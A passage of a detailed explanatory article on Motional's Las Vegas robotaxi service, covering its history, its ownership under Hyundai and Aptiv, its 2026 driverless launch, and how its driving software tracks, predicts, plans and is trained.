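# Motional's driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas

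## Motional and the plan it announced in January 2026

Motional is an American self-driving car company with its headquarters in Boston and its main test base in Las Vegas. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, owns most of it. On 8 January 2026, during the week of the CES technology fair, Motional told reporters in Las Vegas that it would start a commercial driverless ride-hailing service there by the end of the year. Driverless rides began on Uber's app on 2 December 2026, as Broderick reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026).

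Motional had already made almost the same promise for 2023 and failed to keep it. Within months of the missed date, one of its two founding owners stopped funding the company, about 40% of the staff lost their jobs, and the cars stopped taking passengers. That history matters in judging the December launch, as does the fact that Motional committed itself to rather little in January.

### Robotaxis, safety operators and Level 4

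A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers and is driven by software. Companies usually start with a safety operator, an employee who sits behind the wheel, watches the road and can take over. Motional calls this person a "vehicle operator". A ride is supervised while the operator is in the car and driverless once the operator is removed. In March 2026, Motional likewise defined a fully driverless service as one with no human operator in the vehicle.

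An uneventful supervised trip is weak evidence about how a driverless one would go. The main difficulty is rare mistakes, and on a supervised trip the company can still count on a human to catch them. A passenger may see little difference between the two, since the wheel turns by itself in both.

SAE International, an engineers' organization that writes standards for the car industry, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human must constantly watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives but can prompt the human to take back control. At Level 4, the system does all the driving without supervision, but only within set limits on roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which engineers call its operational design domain. Level 5 has no such limits.

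A Level 4 grade alone is therefore not very informative. A Level 4 car does not have to handle all conditions everywhere, as The Next Web noted in *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). It might be able to drive on only six streets in dry weather, or it might cover a whole metropolitan area. The grade also doesn't require an empty driver's seat. The cars that Motional put on Uber's app in March 2026 were Level 4-capable and had an operator aboard.

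### From nuTonomy to Motional

Motional's technology goes back to two university spin-offs founded in 2013, nuTonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ottomatika from Carnegie Mellon. nuTonomy ran a trial of self-driving taxis in Singapore in 2016. Delphi, a large car parts maker, bought Ottomatika in 2015 and nuTonomy in 2017. It took the name Aptiv and combined the two into a single autonomous driving team. In 2018 that team began carrying Lyft customers in Las Vegas, with a safety operator in the car.

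Aptiv had self-driving software but no car factory. In March 2020 it completed a 50:50 joint venture with Hyundai, valued at $4 billion. According to S&P Global's *Aptiv, Hyundai Motor Group complete establishment of autonomous driving JV*, Hyundai was to contribute design, engineering and manufacturing, and Aptiv its driving technology. The partners planned to sell the resulting technology to carmakers, robotaxi firms and fleet operators. The venture took the name Motional a few months later, and Karl Iagnemma, the founder of nuTonomy, ran it. Motional dates its robotaxi service to 2018, which includes two years of Aptiv's work before the joint venture.

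Motional (2021) reported that by February 2021 the Lyft service had given more than 100,000 rides, with no incident in which the robotaxi was at fault. The same release announced the company's first tests with an empty driver's seat. Several cars drove themselves on public roads in Las Vegas that month, through intersections and unprotected turns (turns across traffic without a green arrow) and among cyclists and pedestrians. Nevada had given permission in November 2020. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, endorsed the tests after spending 18 months reviewing Motional's designs, test results and training.

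Motional called these cars driverless, but they did not fully meet its own 2026 definition of the term. A "safety steward" sat in the passenger seat, followed the route and could stop the car. TÜV SÜD's endorsement covered testing with a steward present. Motional reported that no steward had needed to step in.

### The promise for 2023

In August 2022, Motional introduced a robotaxi version of Hyundai's electric Ioniq 5 on Lyft's app in Las Vegas and said that a fully driverless service would follow in 2023, then spread to other large American cities (Motional, 2022). Iagnemma said the launch showed the company was "on track to deliver a fully driverless service next year". The car already had some features that a driverless service would need. Riders could unlock the doors from the app, start the trip themselves and call customer support from a screen.

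Four months later, Motional (2022) announced that the same cars would carry Uber customers in Las Vegas, with operators for the time being, and again gave 2023 as the goal for opening a driverless service to the public. This was the first service under a ten-year agreement that the two companies thought could reach millions of riders. They planned to launch in Los Angeles next.

Neither service went driverless in 2023. Hyundai did start producing the Ioniq 5 robotaxi intended for driverless service that year, according to Tech Brew's *Hyundai-backed AV company Motional gets back on the road* (2026).

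It is unclear whether Uber gave a few preselected riders a trip without an operator in 2023. The Next Web reports that a human safety operator was present on all of the pilot rides, and TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026) likewise reports human monitors in the cars that Motional tested with Uber from 2022. Either way, Motional's cars had already driven with an empty driver's seat in tests in 2021 and again in December 2025, when Laura Major, the company's present chief executive, took a driverless ride in Las Vegas. The first commercial driverless service, open to ordinary Uber customers, began on 2 December 2026.

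### The 2024 crisis and who owns Motional now

Early in 2024, Aptiv decided to stop funding Motional. Its chief executive, Kevin Clark, told investors on the fourth-quarter earnings call that Motional was still making technical progress, but that Aptiv was looking for ways to reduce its stake. He cited costs, mainly for hardware. Carlson and Hazarika, writing for S&P Global, took the decision as a sign of wider doubt in the industry about whether robotaxis would ever earn back the investment.

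Aptiv expected an equity loss of about $340 million for 2024, according to The Next Web. An equity loss is an owner's share of the losses of a company it partly owns, which the owner must record in its own accounts even though it pays no cash. Aptiv owned half of Motional, so if all of that loss came from Motional, the venture was on course to lose about $680 million that year.

Hyundai stepped in, and the ownership changed in several moves, which Aptiv sets out in its annual report for 2025:

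| Date | What happened | Aptiv's share of the common stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Hyundai and Aptiv form the venture | 50% |
| 2 May 2024 | Hyundai invests $475 million in Motional | about 44% |
| 16 May 2024 | Aptiv sells 11% to Hyundai for about $448 million and exchanges about 21% for preferred shares | about 15% |
| 30 May 2025 | Hyundai invests about $440 million more | about 13% |

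Aptiv's common stake in the third row is higher than the 12% left by subtracting 11 and 21 from 44, because the exchange also reduced the total number of common shares. Suppose there were 100 common shares on the morning of 16 May and Aptiv held 44. It sold 11 and exchanged 21 for preferred shares, which normally rank ahead of common stock when a company pays out money. That left Aptiv with 12 of the remaining 79 common shares, or about 15%, and Hyundai with 67, or about 85%.

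Hyundai committed nearly $1 billion to the rescue, but only $475 million of it went to Motional. The other $448 million went to Aptiv for an 11% stake in Motional. That price values the whole company at about $4.1 billion, roughly what it was worth when it started four years earlier.

Since May 2024, Motional has therefore been a Hyundai company with Aptiv as a minority shareholder, and descriptions of it as an equal venture of the two are out of date. Aptiv still has a substantial investment in it. Aptiv's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to 31 March 2026, still gives the common stake as about 13%, with a book value of $234 million, and values the preferred shares at another $899 million. Counting common and preferred shares equally, Aptiv held about a third of Motional after the 2024 deal (33 of the 100 shares in the example), and Hyundai's later investment has diluted that only somewhat.

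The Next Web reported that Aptiv led a $550 million funding round in August 2025 that valued Motional at $6.5 billion, but that round probably never took place, at least not in that form. Aptiv's filed accounts, which are much better evidence, record one Motional funding round in 2025, Hyundai's in May, and state that Aptiv took no part in it. The book value of Aptiv's preferred shares in Motional did not change that year, and that of its common shares fell.

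Despite the new funding, Motional cut about 550 jobs in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, California and Massachusetts. This was around 40% of its staff, which implies a workforce of nearly 1,400 before the cuts and a little over 800 after. It stopped all commercial rides and deliveries, and postponed the driverless service it had planned around its second-generation system. Iagnemma stepped down in September 2024. The Next Web traces the target of a driverless service by the end of 2026 to this restructuring. If so, the January 2026 announcement confirmed a date set about a year and a half earlier.

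### What Motional promised on 8 January 2026

The briefing took place at Motional's technical centre in Las Vegas. The plan ran in stages:

1. Employees would ride first, with a safety operator. This had already begun: Major (2026), in *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas*, dates the start to late 2025. The area took in parts of the Strip, including the pick-up zones at hotels and casinos, as well as downtown and the Town Square shopping district near the airport.
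2. Later in 2026 the public would get supervised rides through a ride-hailing company that Motional did not yet name. *Motional puts AI at center of robotaxi reboot* (2026) pointed to its existing ties with Lyft and Uber. It turned out to be Uber, in March.
3. By the end of the year the operator would leave the car and the commercial driverless service would begin.
4. Pittsburgh would follow, and perhaps cities abroad.

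Major explained the choice of cities to Tech Brew. Las Vegas has a modern grid, wide roads, dense traffic and constant lane changes. Pittsburgh has narrow winding streets, bridges and tunnels, and is closer to European driving conditions. The idea is that a system that can handle both should be able to handle most places. Kim reported in *Motional Driverless Robotaxis Log '80 Trips Around the Earth' Accident-Free* (2026) that the head of Hyundai's global strategy office said the group was exploring a service in Korea, among other regions, and that Hyundai was also considering how Motional's experience could inform the software for its ordinary cars.

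The third stage matters most, but Motional gave few details about it beyond a date. Major's only comment on the scale of the year-end launch was that Motional would first expand around Las Vegas and also planned to expand in Pittsburgh. Neither Kim nor Tech Brew reports how many cars the driverless service will have, what it will charge, or which hours and streets it will cover. Motional could have kept its promise with a handful of cars on a few routes. That target was much easier to meet than the company's 2022 talk of several cities and millions of riders.

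Major gave three grounds for confidence in the plan: the supervised employee service, the driverless testing that had already begun in Las Vegas, and more than 130,000 customer rides and deliveries in three cities. The driverless testing is the strongest evidence, because the cars were already operating as the plan required, though without customers. The 130,000 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes deliveries, though press reports gave it as 130,000 rides. And since the Lyft service had already passed 100,000 rides by February 2021, most of that experience predates the Ioniq 5 robotaxi, and nearly all of it predates the present software.

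According to the headline of Kim's article, driverless cars have gone 80 times round the Earth without an accident. The article itself reports 2 million miles of autonomous driving without an at-fault accident. This claim is narrower because it doesn't rule out collisions that someone else caused, and autonomous miles include those with an operator watching.

Journalists got to try the cars. A Tech Brew reporter rode about ten miles through highway traffic and the crowds on the Strip, and the operator never intervened. The car stopped suddenly once, when an oncoming vehicle tried to turn at the same moment, and continued within seconds. That is a decent demonstration, but one good ride is little evidence of how often a car would need help over thousands of rides.

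Major also said that before the 2024 pause, Motional had a safe driverless system, but not one affordable enough to expand to other cities, and it saw that advances in AI might close that gap. So it made the "very hard decision" to stop commercial work, "to slow down in the near term so that we could speed up". She did not attribute the pause to Aptiv.

This is hard to accept as a complete account. Aptiv, one of Motional's two backers, had announced the end of its funding before the restructuring, and Motional was about to lose 40% of its staff, so it was not choosing its pace freely. Still, the two explanations overlap more than they conflict. Clark's complaint was that the technology cost too much to deliver, and Major concedes much the same. The loss of funding probably explains why Motional stopped when it did, while Major's reasoning explains why it used the time to rebuild the driving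 system around large neural networks. Major says that if the traffic lights look different in the next city, engineers no longer have to redevelop that part of the system; they collect some data there and train the model on it.

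## How the driving system turns sensor data into driving

Motional hopes to enter new cities cheaply, which depends on changing how it builds its driving software. Until the 2024 pause it used a modular system, in which separate parts recognise objects, predict their movements and plan a path, each passing its output to the next. Since then it has been moving towards an end-to-end system, in which one trained network, or several trained jointly, maps sensor data to a driving path. The current system is probably still somewhere between the two.

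The driving system uses neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by giving it examples and adjusting those numbers to correct its errors, so they do not have to write every rule themselves.

### A pedestrian steps out: the modular version

Suppose a Motional car is approaching a Las Vegas casino's pick-up point at 10 miles an hour when a man with a suitcase, partly hidden by a parked shuttle van, steps off the kerb. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, gives the traditional sequence for dealing with him as sensors, perception, tracking, prediction and rule-based planning. A control step then carries out the plan.

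The perception software takes in camera images, distances from lidar (which times laser pulses), and positions and speeds from radar. It combines them, a step engineers call sensor fusion, because each sensor is weak where another is strong. For example, a camera can show that an object is a person but is poor at measuring distance, while lidar measures distance well but is much worse at identifying objects. The output is a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a label such as "pedestrian". According to Motional's *DriverlessEd Chapter 7* (2023), an introduction for the public, the company's cars did this for objects up to about 300 metres away and then placed them on a three-dimensional model of the lanes, traffic lights and speed bumps.

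Tracking takes these lists, one for each instant, and works out which boxes belong to the same object. Sun (2025), in *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy*, divides the work into three jobs: combining what the detectors report, linking detections over time, and estimating each object's motion. A popular traditional tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between a forecast and a correction:

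new estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the sensors are likely to be more accurate than the filter's forecast. If the man was 2.00 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second, the filter predicts that he will be 1.86 metres away a tenth of a second later. If the sensors then measure 1.76 metres and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 1.83 metres. The filter adjusts its estimate of his speed in a similar way. The output is a track, which consists of an identity number, a position and a velocity.

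The filter looks back only one step, and Sun reports that Motional's tracker has failed when detectors made errors or something blocked the view. If the man disappears behind the van for a second, the filter has no measurements to correct its forecast. A hand-written rule then sets how long the system keeps his track. If the system deletes the track too early, it treats him as a new object when he reappears and has to estimate his speed from scratch.

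Prediction uses the tracks and the map to compute where each object may go next. It produces a set of possible paths with probabilities, perhaps 70% that the man waits and 30% that he crosses. In 2023 Motional's cars recalculated these predictions ten times a second. At 10 miles an hour, a car moves about 45 centimetres between calculations.

The planner uses those paths, the map and the route to compute a trajectory, which specifies where the car should be over the next few seconds and how fast it should be going. In a rule-based planner, engineers set rules, such as speed limits, following distances and a ban on double parking, and the program searches for a trajectory that satisfies them. Here the car should slow down and stop short of the man.

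The control system turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, brakes and motor, and continually compares the car's actual speed and position with the plan. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), a drive-by-wire interface (electronic signals in place of mechanical linkages) connects the driving software to Hyundai's vehicle platform in the Ioniq 5.

Small delays anywhere in this chain matter. From 10 miles an hour, a gentle stop takes about 3.3 metres and an emergency stop about 1.4, assuming braking at 3 and 7 metres per second squared. At that speed, the car covers 2.2 metres in half a second. So if the system predicts half a second earlier that the man will step out, it can brake gently instead of making an emergency stop.

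### Why modular systems are costly to extend

Hu acknowledges that the modular design is easy to interpret and to debug part by part, but sees four drawbacks. Each part passes on only the information engineers chose to include. Small errors grow as they pass from one part to the next. Rules become brittle as engineers add more of them, and they adapt poorly to situations that human drivers handle from experience.

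In the casino forecourt, for example, the man may be looking at his phone. A human driver would notice this at once, but if the tracker's output has no field for it, the planner can't use it. If the tracker also overestimates his speed by only 0.3 metres a second, his predicted position three seconds ahead will be off by 0.9 metres. That is enough for the system to predict that he will be in the car's lane when he actually stops at the kerb.

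Rules cause a different problem because they need exceptions. People stand within a step of the lane at a casino all day, so a car that had to stop for anyone that close would never reach the pick-up bay. An exception for people who are standing still would cover this man only until he moved. Each further exception can conflict with other rules, such as one against stopping in a traffic lane, and Hu writes that such conflicts make the planner increasingly difficult to debug and to extend to new places.

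Replacing rules with many small networks only partly solves this. Major (2025), in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models*, argues that a small specialised model is quick to develop and expensive to maintain. In each new city or neighbourhood, every model needs its own round of data selection, development, evaluation and repair of unusual cases, and a company can end up with a separate team for each. With 20 models and five cities, that would be 100 rounds of work. With four models it would be 20, though each round would be larger. (The numbers are only an illustration; Major does not give a count of Motional's models.)

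Sun points out that when engineers retrain an early model, its outputs change, and the later models that use them may need retraining too. A better detector can therefore make the car drive worse for a while, because the tracker was trained to handle the old detector's mistakes.

### Why a single network is hard to check

An alternative is a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. No information is lost at hand-written boundaries, and engineers have only one model to retrain. But if the car fails to brake for the man, they have a much harder time finding out why. The network may have failed to detect him, classified him as part of the van, or detected him and predicted that he would wait. In a modular system, engineers can see each of these errors at a different point.

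A single network is also hard to constrain. In a modular system, an engineer can add a rule to the planner against passing a school bus with its lights flashing, then test it. With a single network, the engineer has to add training examples, retrain, and check that nothing else has gotten worse. Engineers can make a single network more like a modular system by having it produce intermediate outputs, such as a list of the pedestrians it has detected, but it might list a pedestrian correctly and still choose a path that ignores them.

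Major says a purely end-to-end approach can provide at most "80-90% - maybe even 95%" of a solution, which is not enough to take the human out of the car. She does not say what the percentage counts, so it is better read as a figure of speech than as a measurement. She is also arguing for her own company's alternative. Russell Ong, who used to work at the robotaxi company Zoox and now leads product management at the data company iMerit, raised a similar concern. He told Tech Brew that it can be difficult to understand why an AI system made a decision, and therefore to validate it publicly.

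### Motional's middle course

Major told Tech Brew that Motional was "somewhere in the middle of these two approaches". The company plans to refine specialised models that already work and make them larger so that they generalise to places they were not built for, merging models with related jobs along the way. Motional calls the results large driving models. Major describes them as embodied foundation models, which are large networks that learn from broad data, serve many tasks, and control a physical machine.

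Motional plans to use several large models. Major describes a set with "the right number" of models, few enough to be cheap to maintain but enough to let engineers see where in the chain a problem began. Kapania (2025), in *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?*, likewise describes driving systems as consolidating from many small models into several large ones. *Motional Reboots Its Robotaxi Strategy With an AI-First Approach*, a second-hand account from ChatAI, says Motional is merging its models into a single backbone while keeping smaller ones available to developers. The two descriptions could both be right if several models share one large core, but the posts by Motional's own staff, which describe several models, are the better evidence.

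Most of these models are transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A transformer represents each item in a scene as a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, computes how relevant every other item is to that one and updates the list with a weighted mix of the others. For the man at the kerb, the network might give a large weight to the van that blocks the view of him and almost none to a parked car 50 metres away. The network learns during training how to assign these weights, so engineers do not have to list which relationships matter.

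### The same pedestrian in the new system

Perception still comes first and produces detections. The first clear difference is in tracking, where Motional has replaced the sequence of separate steps with a single transformer, which Sun calls the unified tracker. It takes in the existing tracks and the new measurements and applies attention twice. Attention among the objects lets each track reflect the object's surroundings, so the man's track can include the fact that a van stands in front of him. Attention between objects and measurements determines which of the new readings belong to him.

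The tracker outputs each object's identity, position and motion together, along with a decision on whether to keep tracking it. That decision used to be based on hand-written rules. Now the network can learn that a person behind a van normally gives a weak signal for a while, and so should be tracked for longer than a faint reading in the open. The tracker can handle irregular outlines as well as boxes, which helps with objects that a box fits badly.

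Sun expects less maintenance, and less delay because the car runs one network once instead of several in turn. He also expects training to improve. A network learns by tracing an error backwards through its calculations, and ordinary code between two networks usually breaks that trace. In a single tracker, training can use an error in the man's estimated speed to correct how the network linked his detections. These gains are plausible, but Sun gives no measurements of accuracy, delay or maintenance effort, so it is unclear how much better the unified tracker is than a good Kalman filter.

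Prediction and planning change more. Motional's prediction network, PredictNet, encodes the tracks and the map as lists of numbers that represent the whole scene. In the older design, the planner would have received only the finished predictions, perhaps "30% likely to cross". In the design that Hu describes, the planner works from the encoded scene itself, in three stages:

1. PredictNet encodes the scene, including how the man, the van and the robotaxi may affect one another.
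2. PredictNet proposes a small set of trajectories for the car, and a conventional optimisation program adds more, so that the set covers most of what the car could sensibly do. For this scene it might include keeping speed, easing off, stopping gently, stopping hard and steering round him.
3. A second trained model, the ranker, scores the candidates for safety, comfort and likeness to human driving. The best one goes to control.

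Joining prediction to planning addresses a weakness of the old sequence. The man is more likely to cross if the car slows down, but a system that predicts his path before planning the car's cannot easily take this into account. Motional at first trained prediction and planning separately. Hu reports that training them together improved performance further, but again gives no figures.

This design also shows what Major means by keeping enough "introspection". If the car brakes too late, engineers can check whether the tracker was following the man, whether PredictNet predicted that he would cross, whether a gentle stop was among the candidates, and how the ranker scored it. This lets them locate the failure, but they can't read off why the ranker scored a worse candidate higher, because the scoring depends on numbers learned in training. Researchers from Motional and MIT have proposed a method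 called CW-Net for that problem.

The cars' behaviour models may not yet take account of a pedestrian looking at a phone or a police officer directing traffic, which would help at a casino. Kapania writes that better vision could make this possible, but he presents it as a future development.

### What Motional has measured

Kapania reports that, over about a year, Motional made the training dataset for the behaviour model it uses for prediction 40 times larger and selected more difficult cases for it, such as jaywalkers and buses cutting in. On-road comfort scores improved by nearly 50%. Motional then made the model five times larger, which took considerable engineering because a larger network needs more computing power and the car's supply is fixed. Early results suggested another 30–50% gain in comfort.

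Comfort is judged partly from passengers' or testers' impressions and partly from automatic measurements. Prediction errors can make the ride less comfortable. If the model wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will cut in, the robotaxi brakes lightly for no reason. At a casino, if the model predicted that everyone at the kerb would step out, the car would brake repeatedly all the way to the door.

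But a more comfortable ride may not be safer. A car can drive more smoothly because it stops braking for imaginary hazards, or because it brakes less for all hazards, including real ones. Determining which has happened requires knowing how often and how early the model predicts real hazards. Motional measures how early the model predicted a real cut-in by examining several seconds of consecutive predictions, but Kapania explains this measure without giving its results. He also doesn't give the starting level of the comfort scores or define what a 50% improvement in them means.

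He is more open about the weakness of the standard academic measure, average displacement error, which is the average distance between where the model predicted an object would be and where it went. If 100 people are standing at a kerb and two step out and walk for three seconds at 1.4 metres a second, a model that predicts everyone will stay put is right about 98 of them and wrong about the other two by an average of 2.1 metres over the three seconds. Its average error across all 100 people is only about 4 centimetres. A model that predicts both crossings but is 10 centimetres off for everybody scores worse. Kapania's team found that improvements in such aggregate scores do not always make the car drive better, so it also tests new models on specific situations.

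Larger models also brought a new kind of error, which Kapania compares to the hallucinations of language models. The network predicts something physically or practically unrealistic, for instance that a car slowing for a stop sign is about to parallel park. To reduce these errors, Motional uses training methods that favour realistic motion, checks odd training examples more closely, and runs tests meant to keep models with many such errors out of the cars. Kapania does not say how common these errors are in the models that pass.

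### How much of the deployed system is end-to-end

The term "end-to-end" has several meanings in Motional's publications. Sun's tracker is end-to-end only in that one network does all of the tracking, starting from finished detections. *MotionTrack* (2023), an earlier research design by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Motional, went further by using a transformer to detect and track objects simultaneously from lidar and camera data. Hu's planner combines prediction and planning but starts from a scene that other parts have already interpreted. None of these systems learns the whole process from sensor data to a driving path.

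Accounts from 2026 suggest that the driving system was still in transition. Major told George (2026), in *Hyundai Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Service*, that the system combined traditional rule-based software with end-to-end models. A few days later, Hyundai's *How Motional's Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible* (2026) described it as "transitioning toward" end-to-end motion planning, with large driving models as the eventual goal. Motional was still developing those models in July, less than five months before the driverless launch, according to Hyundai's *Laura Major, President and CEO of Motional* (2026).

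The 2026 safety self-assessment makes the system look even more traditional, and someone who read only that document would take it for an ordinary modular one. Its diagram of the core system has separate blocks for perception, localisation (working out the car's own position), planning and control. In the accompanying text, the car tracks objects, predicts their paths and passes those predictions to motion planning.

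The diagram may be old. The document's figure numbers run out of order, and the text refers to a technical section that does not exist, which suggests that Motional carried material over from an earlier edition. Motional also warns that the document may not fully match current practice. Or the diagram may be accurate but uninformative, because a box labeled "planning" can contain many rules or one large network.

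The cars now carrying Uber customers probably use a modular chain whose main parts are large trained networks, with prediction and planning closely joined and some hand-written rules remaining. That would fit the engineers' posts, Major's remarks and the diagram. "AI-first" is a fair name for such a system if it isn't taken to mean that one network drives the car. But Motional has not published a description of the software version that went driverless in December, and it could have changed a good deal since the 2025 posts.

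The evidence that the cars run on a vision-language-action model is even weaker. Such a model takes in images and text and outputs actions, usually building on a network already trained on large amounts of both. Developers hope that its general knowledge, such as what a man waving a traffic baton wants drivers to do, carries over to driving. Particle News' *Motional reboots robotaxi program with AI-first stack* (2026), an aggregator's summary, attributes to Major the claim that Motional uses such models. The technical posts by Hu, Kapania and Sun don't describe any. Motional may well be researching them, but that wouldn't show that its cars run on one.

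### The map and the fixed safety checks

Motional's cars still use a map. In 2023, the company mapped every lane, kerb cut, traffic light and crosswalk before starting in each new city. It said the cars could detect all of these themselves but that the map reduced confusion. For example, a traffic light on the Strip is easy to miss among giant LED screens, and snow can cover lane markings in Pittsburgh. The 2026 self-assessment describes an onboard map of lanes, traffic controls and pedestrian areas that helps the car locate itself and interpret its surroundings.

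How much the learned planner depends on the map remains unclear. If it needs the map to locate lanes, a car might stop or follow a lane that no longer exists after a casino moves its pick-up lane overnight. A planner that uses the map only as a guide could cope with the change. The degree of dependence also affects the cost of expansion, because a detailed map takes work to make and keep up to date.

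Major writes of combining AI with "tried and true safety backstops" but doesn't list them. The self-assessment describes automatic emergency braking that runs alongside the driving software, with its own sensing and control hardware, to prevent or soften a forward collision. Motional's *Safety Drives Us*, from around the time of the launch, also describes fault monitors in the main computer, the vehicle controllers and the car itself. When they detect a serious fault, they trigger a minimal risk manoeuvre, which automatically brings the car to a safe stop.

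These protections apply when something has broken or when the car is about to hit something in front of it. If the planner failed to react to the man with the suitcase, emergency braking might still save him. But a planner with no faults can also make bad choices that neither protection would catch, such as drifting towards a cyclist alongside or stopping across a fire lane.

A common remedy is a simple rule-based layer between planner and control that checks whether the chosen path would cause a collision or is physically impossible, and substitutes a safer one if so. Motional may have such a layer, and Major's remark to George about rule-based software would fit with it, but neither Hu's account of the planner nor the two safety documents describes one. Hu says the ranker weighs safety against comfort and human-likeness, but a learned score does not guarantee that the car will never pick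 a dangerous path. The missing description of a rule-based layer is the most important gap in the public account of the system, because such a layer is the most direct answer to the objection that nobody can fully inspect a learned planner.

### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has also moved towards large models. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides by Vanhoucke, treats driving as a kind of conversation. Each road user's trajectory is a sentence, small movements are the words, and a network built much like a language model predicts what comes next. Performance improves with the size of the model and the amount of data, much as Kapania found at Motional. According to a machine-generated podcast summary from TubeGraph, Waymo kept its existing framework and trains very large "teacher" models in the cloud, then uses them to train smaller models that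 run in the car.

Tesla's approach is closer to purely end-to-end, and the company has described its Full Self-Driving software as a single network that turns mainly camera images into driving commands, without lidar. If Major had a particular company in mind when arguing against purely end-to-end systems, it was probably Tesla.

Motional's design looks much closer to Waymo's. Both companies use several kinds of sensor, use language-model techniques to predict movement, and added large models to systems that already worked. The middle course is not very unusual, though Major presents it as different from the rest of the industry's. The pause has a precedent too. Nuro, an American maker of delivery robots, laid off almost half its staff between November 2022 and May 2023 and postponed its next robot to concentrate on more data-driven software, according to Understanding AI's *How transformer-based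 networks are improving self-driving software*.

### Does the new design make expansion cheaper?

Using fewer models should reduce maintenance, and a network that has learned from several cities should need less extra data for the next one. Pedestrians step out from behind vans in similar ways in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh, so a large shared model can learn from both cities, whereas a rule that an engineer tuned to one forecourt may be useless at another.

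There is no public evidence yet of how large the saving is. Motional has not published how much engineering time or money it takes to prepare its software for a new city, either before or after the rebuild, and it has a commercial service in only one city. A convincing test would be to take the software to an unfamiliar city, count how often it needs help, train it on a limited amount of local data, and count again. Pittsburgh is not quite suitable for this test because Motional already tests there and trains on the data. A successful launch there would show that the system can handle two very different cities, but not that adding a third would take little time or money.

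Waymo's record also makes the claim harder to assess. George reported that in January 2026 Waymo was aiming to be in more than two dozen cities by the end of the year. This suggests a company can expand quickly without discarding its existing framework, though Waymo has far more money than Motional, and its own use of large models may be part of why it can expand quickly.

Software is only one of the costs of entering a new city, which also needs mapping, local testing, permits, depots and cars. A larger network does not reduce most of these costs. Motional appears to recognise this. AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that the company makes broader growth conditional on a new vehicle platform and cheaper technology. If that is right, Motional could make its software easy to move between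 cities and still be unable to afford many more cities with the present car.

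## Training, rare situations and explaining the model's decisions

When a Motional car handles a situation badly, the company prefers to find more examples of that situation and retrain the model on them rather than write a new rule. But useful examples are scarce. Major (2025), in *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimates that drivers meet really challenging situations less than 1% of the time, so most of what a fleet records is routine. She considers the design of the training data more important than its volume.

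### From driving logs to training data

If a car brakes late for a man who steps out from behind a shuttle van, engineers want to find several hundred similar moments in Motional's logs. The logs cover millions of miles, too much for anyone to watch, and a search for a simple condition such as "pedestrian within two metres of the lane" would return too many irrelevant scenes, such as people standing outside Las Vegas casinos.

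Motional built a search tool called Omnitag for this. It relies on embeddings: a large network turns each stretch of log into a list of numbers, and similar scenes get similar lists. Motional takes networks already trained on huge amounts of material from the web and adapts them to driving. An engineer's search then runs roughly like this:

1. The engineer supplies a few examples of the event, and Omnitag retrieves the clips whose numbers are closest to theirs.
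2. The engineer presumably marks which results are right, and these become further examples.
3. A small model trained on the examples goes through the rest of the logs and tags every clip that seems to match. Alternatively, a larger general-purpose model receives the examples in its prompt and tags clips without any extra training.

Motional can improve the small models quickly and use the larger ones to try out new open models as they appear. Omnitag also accepts searches in ordinary language, such as one for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind near a construction site (Motional, 2026).

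A tag only records that a clip contains a jaywalker. Training may also require the jaywalker's exact position in every frame, and people add or check such details on a separate annotation platform. *Accelerating the Human-in-the-Loop Data Engine with Visual Web Apps* (Hart, 2025) describes it as a web application for working with lidar points, video and other sensor data in three dimensions and over time. *Data Mining & Annotation User Interface* (Hart, 2025) explains that processing one of these large files can freeze the browser for hundreds of milliseconds, so the platform does that work in the background. An annotator who triggered 5,000 such delays a day, at 0.3 seconds each, would lose 25 minutes.

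Engineers then retrain the model with the new clips and test it. Motional also uses simulation when it approves new software for the road. If the model passes, it is installed in the cars, which record new logs for the next cycle.

Major does not say how long one cycle takes. This matters because a company that needs six months to correct a mistake must either avoid the places where it happens or accept that its cars will repeat it.

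The Las Vegas cars very probably benefit from this pipeline. Motional uses Omnitag and the annotation platform routinely, and comfort scores on real roads improved with the larger, harder dataset that Kapania describes. But Motional has not said which data it used to train the software it released in December.

### Three kinds of training

Major compares training to coaching an athlete and describes three main methods.

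Unsupervised learning uses recordings that nobody has labelled. She does not describe the training task, but a common one is to give the network the first few seconds of a recording and have it predict what comes next. If a bus pulls out from a stop, the network predicts its path and training corrects the prediction against the path the bus actually took, so nobody has to label the answer. Motional used tens of millions of different scenarios to train the part of its prediction model that encodes the scene. Labels are expensive, so a model trained only on labelled clips would learn from few streets and few kinds of behaviour, and would handle ordinary variation poorly.

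Supervised learning trains a model on examples labelled with the correct answer. In Major's scheme, experts choose and label rare, risky situations, such as a child running out between parked cars at dusk. This is meant to correct a model that does well on average but misses rare events, for instance by predicting that everyone at a kerb will stay put.

But engineers can overdo the correction. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 people recorded at kerbs, or 0.1%, step into the road. If the engineers keep all 100 and only 900 of the others, 10% of the people in the training set step out. A model that learns this rate will overestimate the danger a hundredfold, and if the car slows whenever the risk exceeds 5%, it will slow for everybody. Major warns of this over-conservative driving and of the opposite, a model that drives smoothly and assertively but not cautiously enough to prevent accidents.

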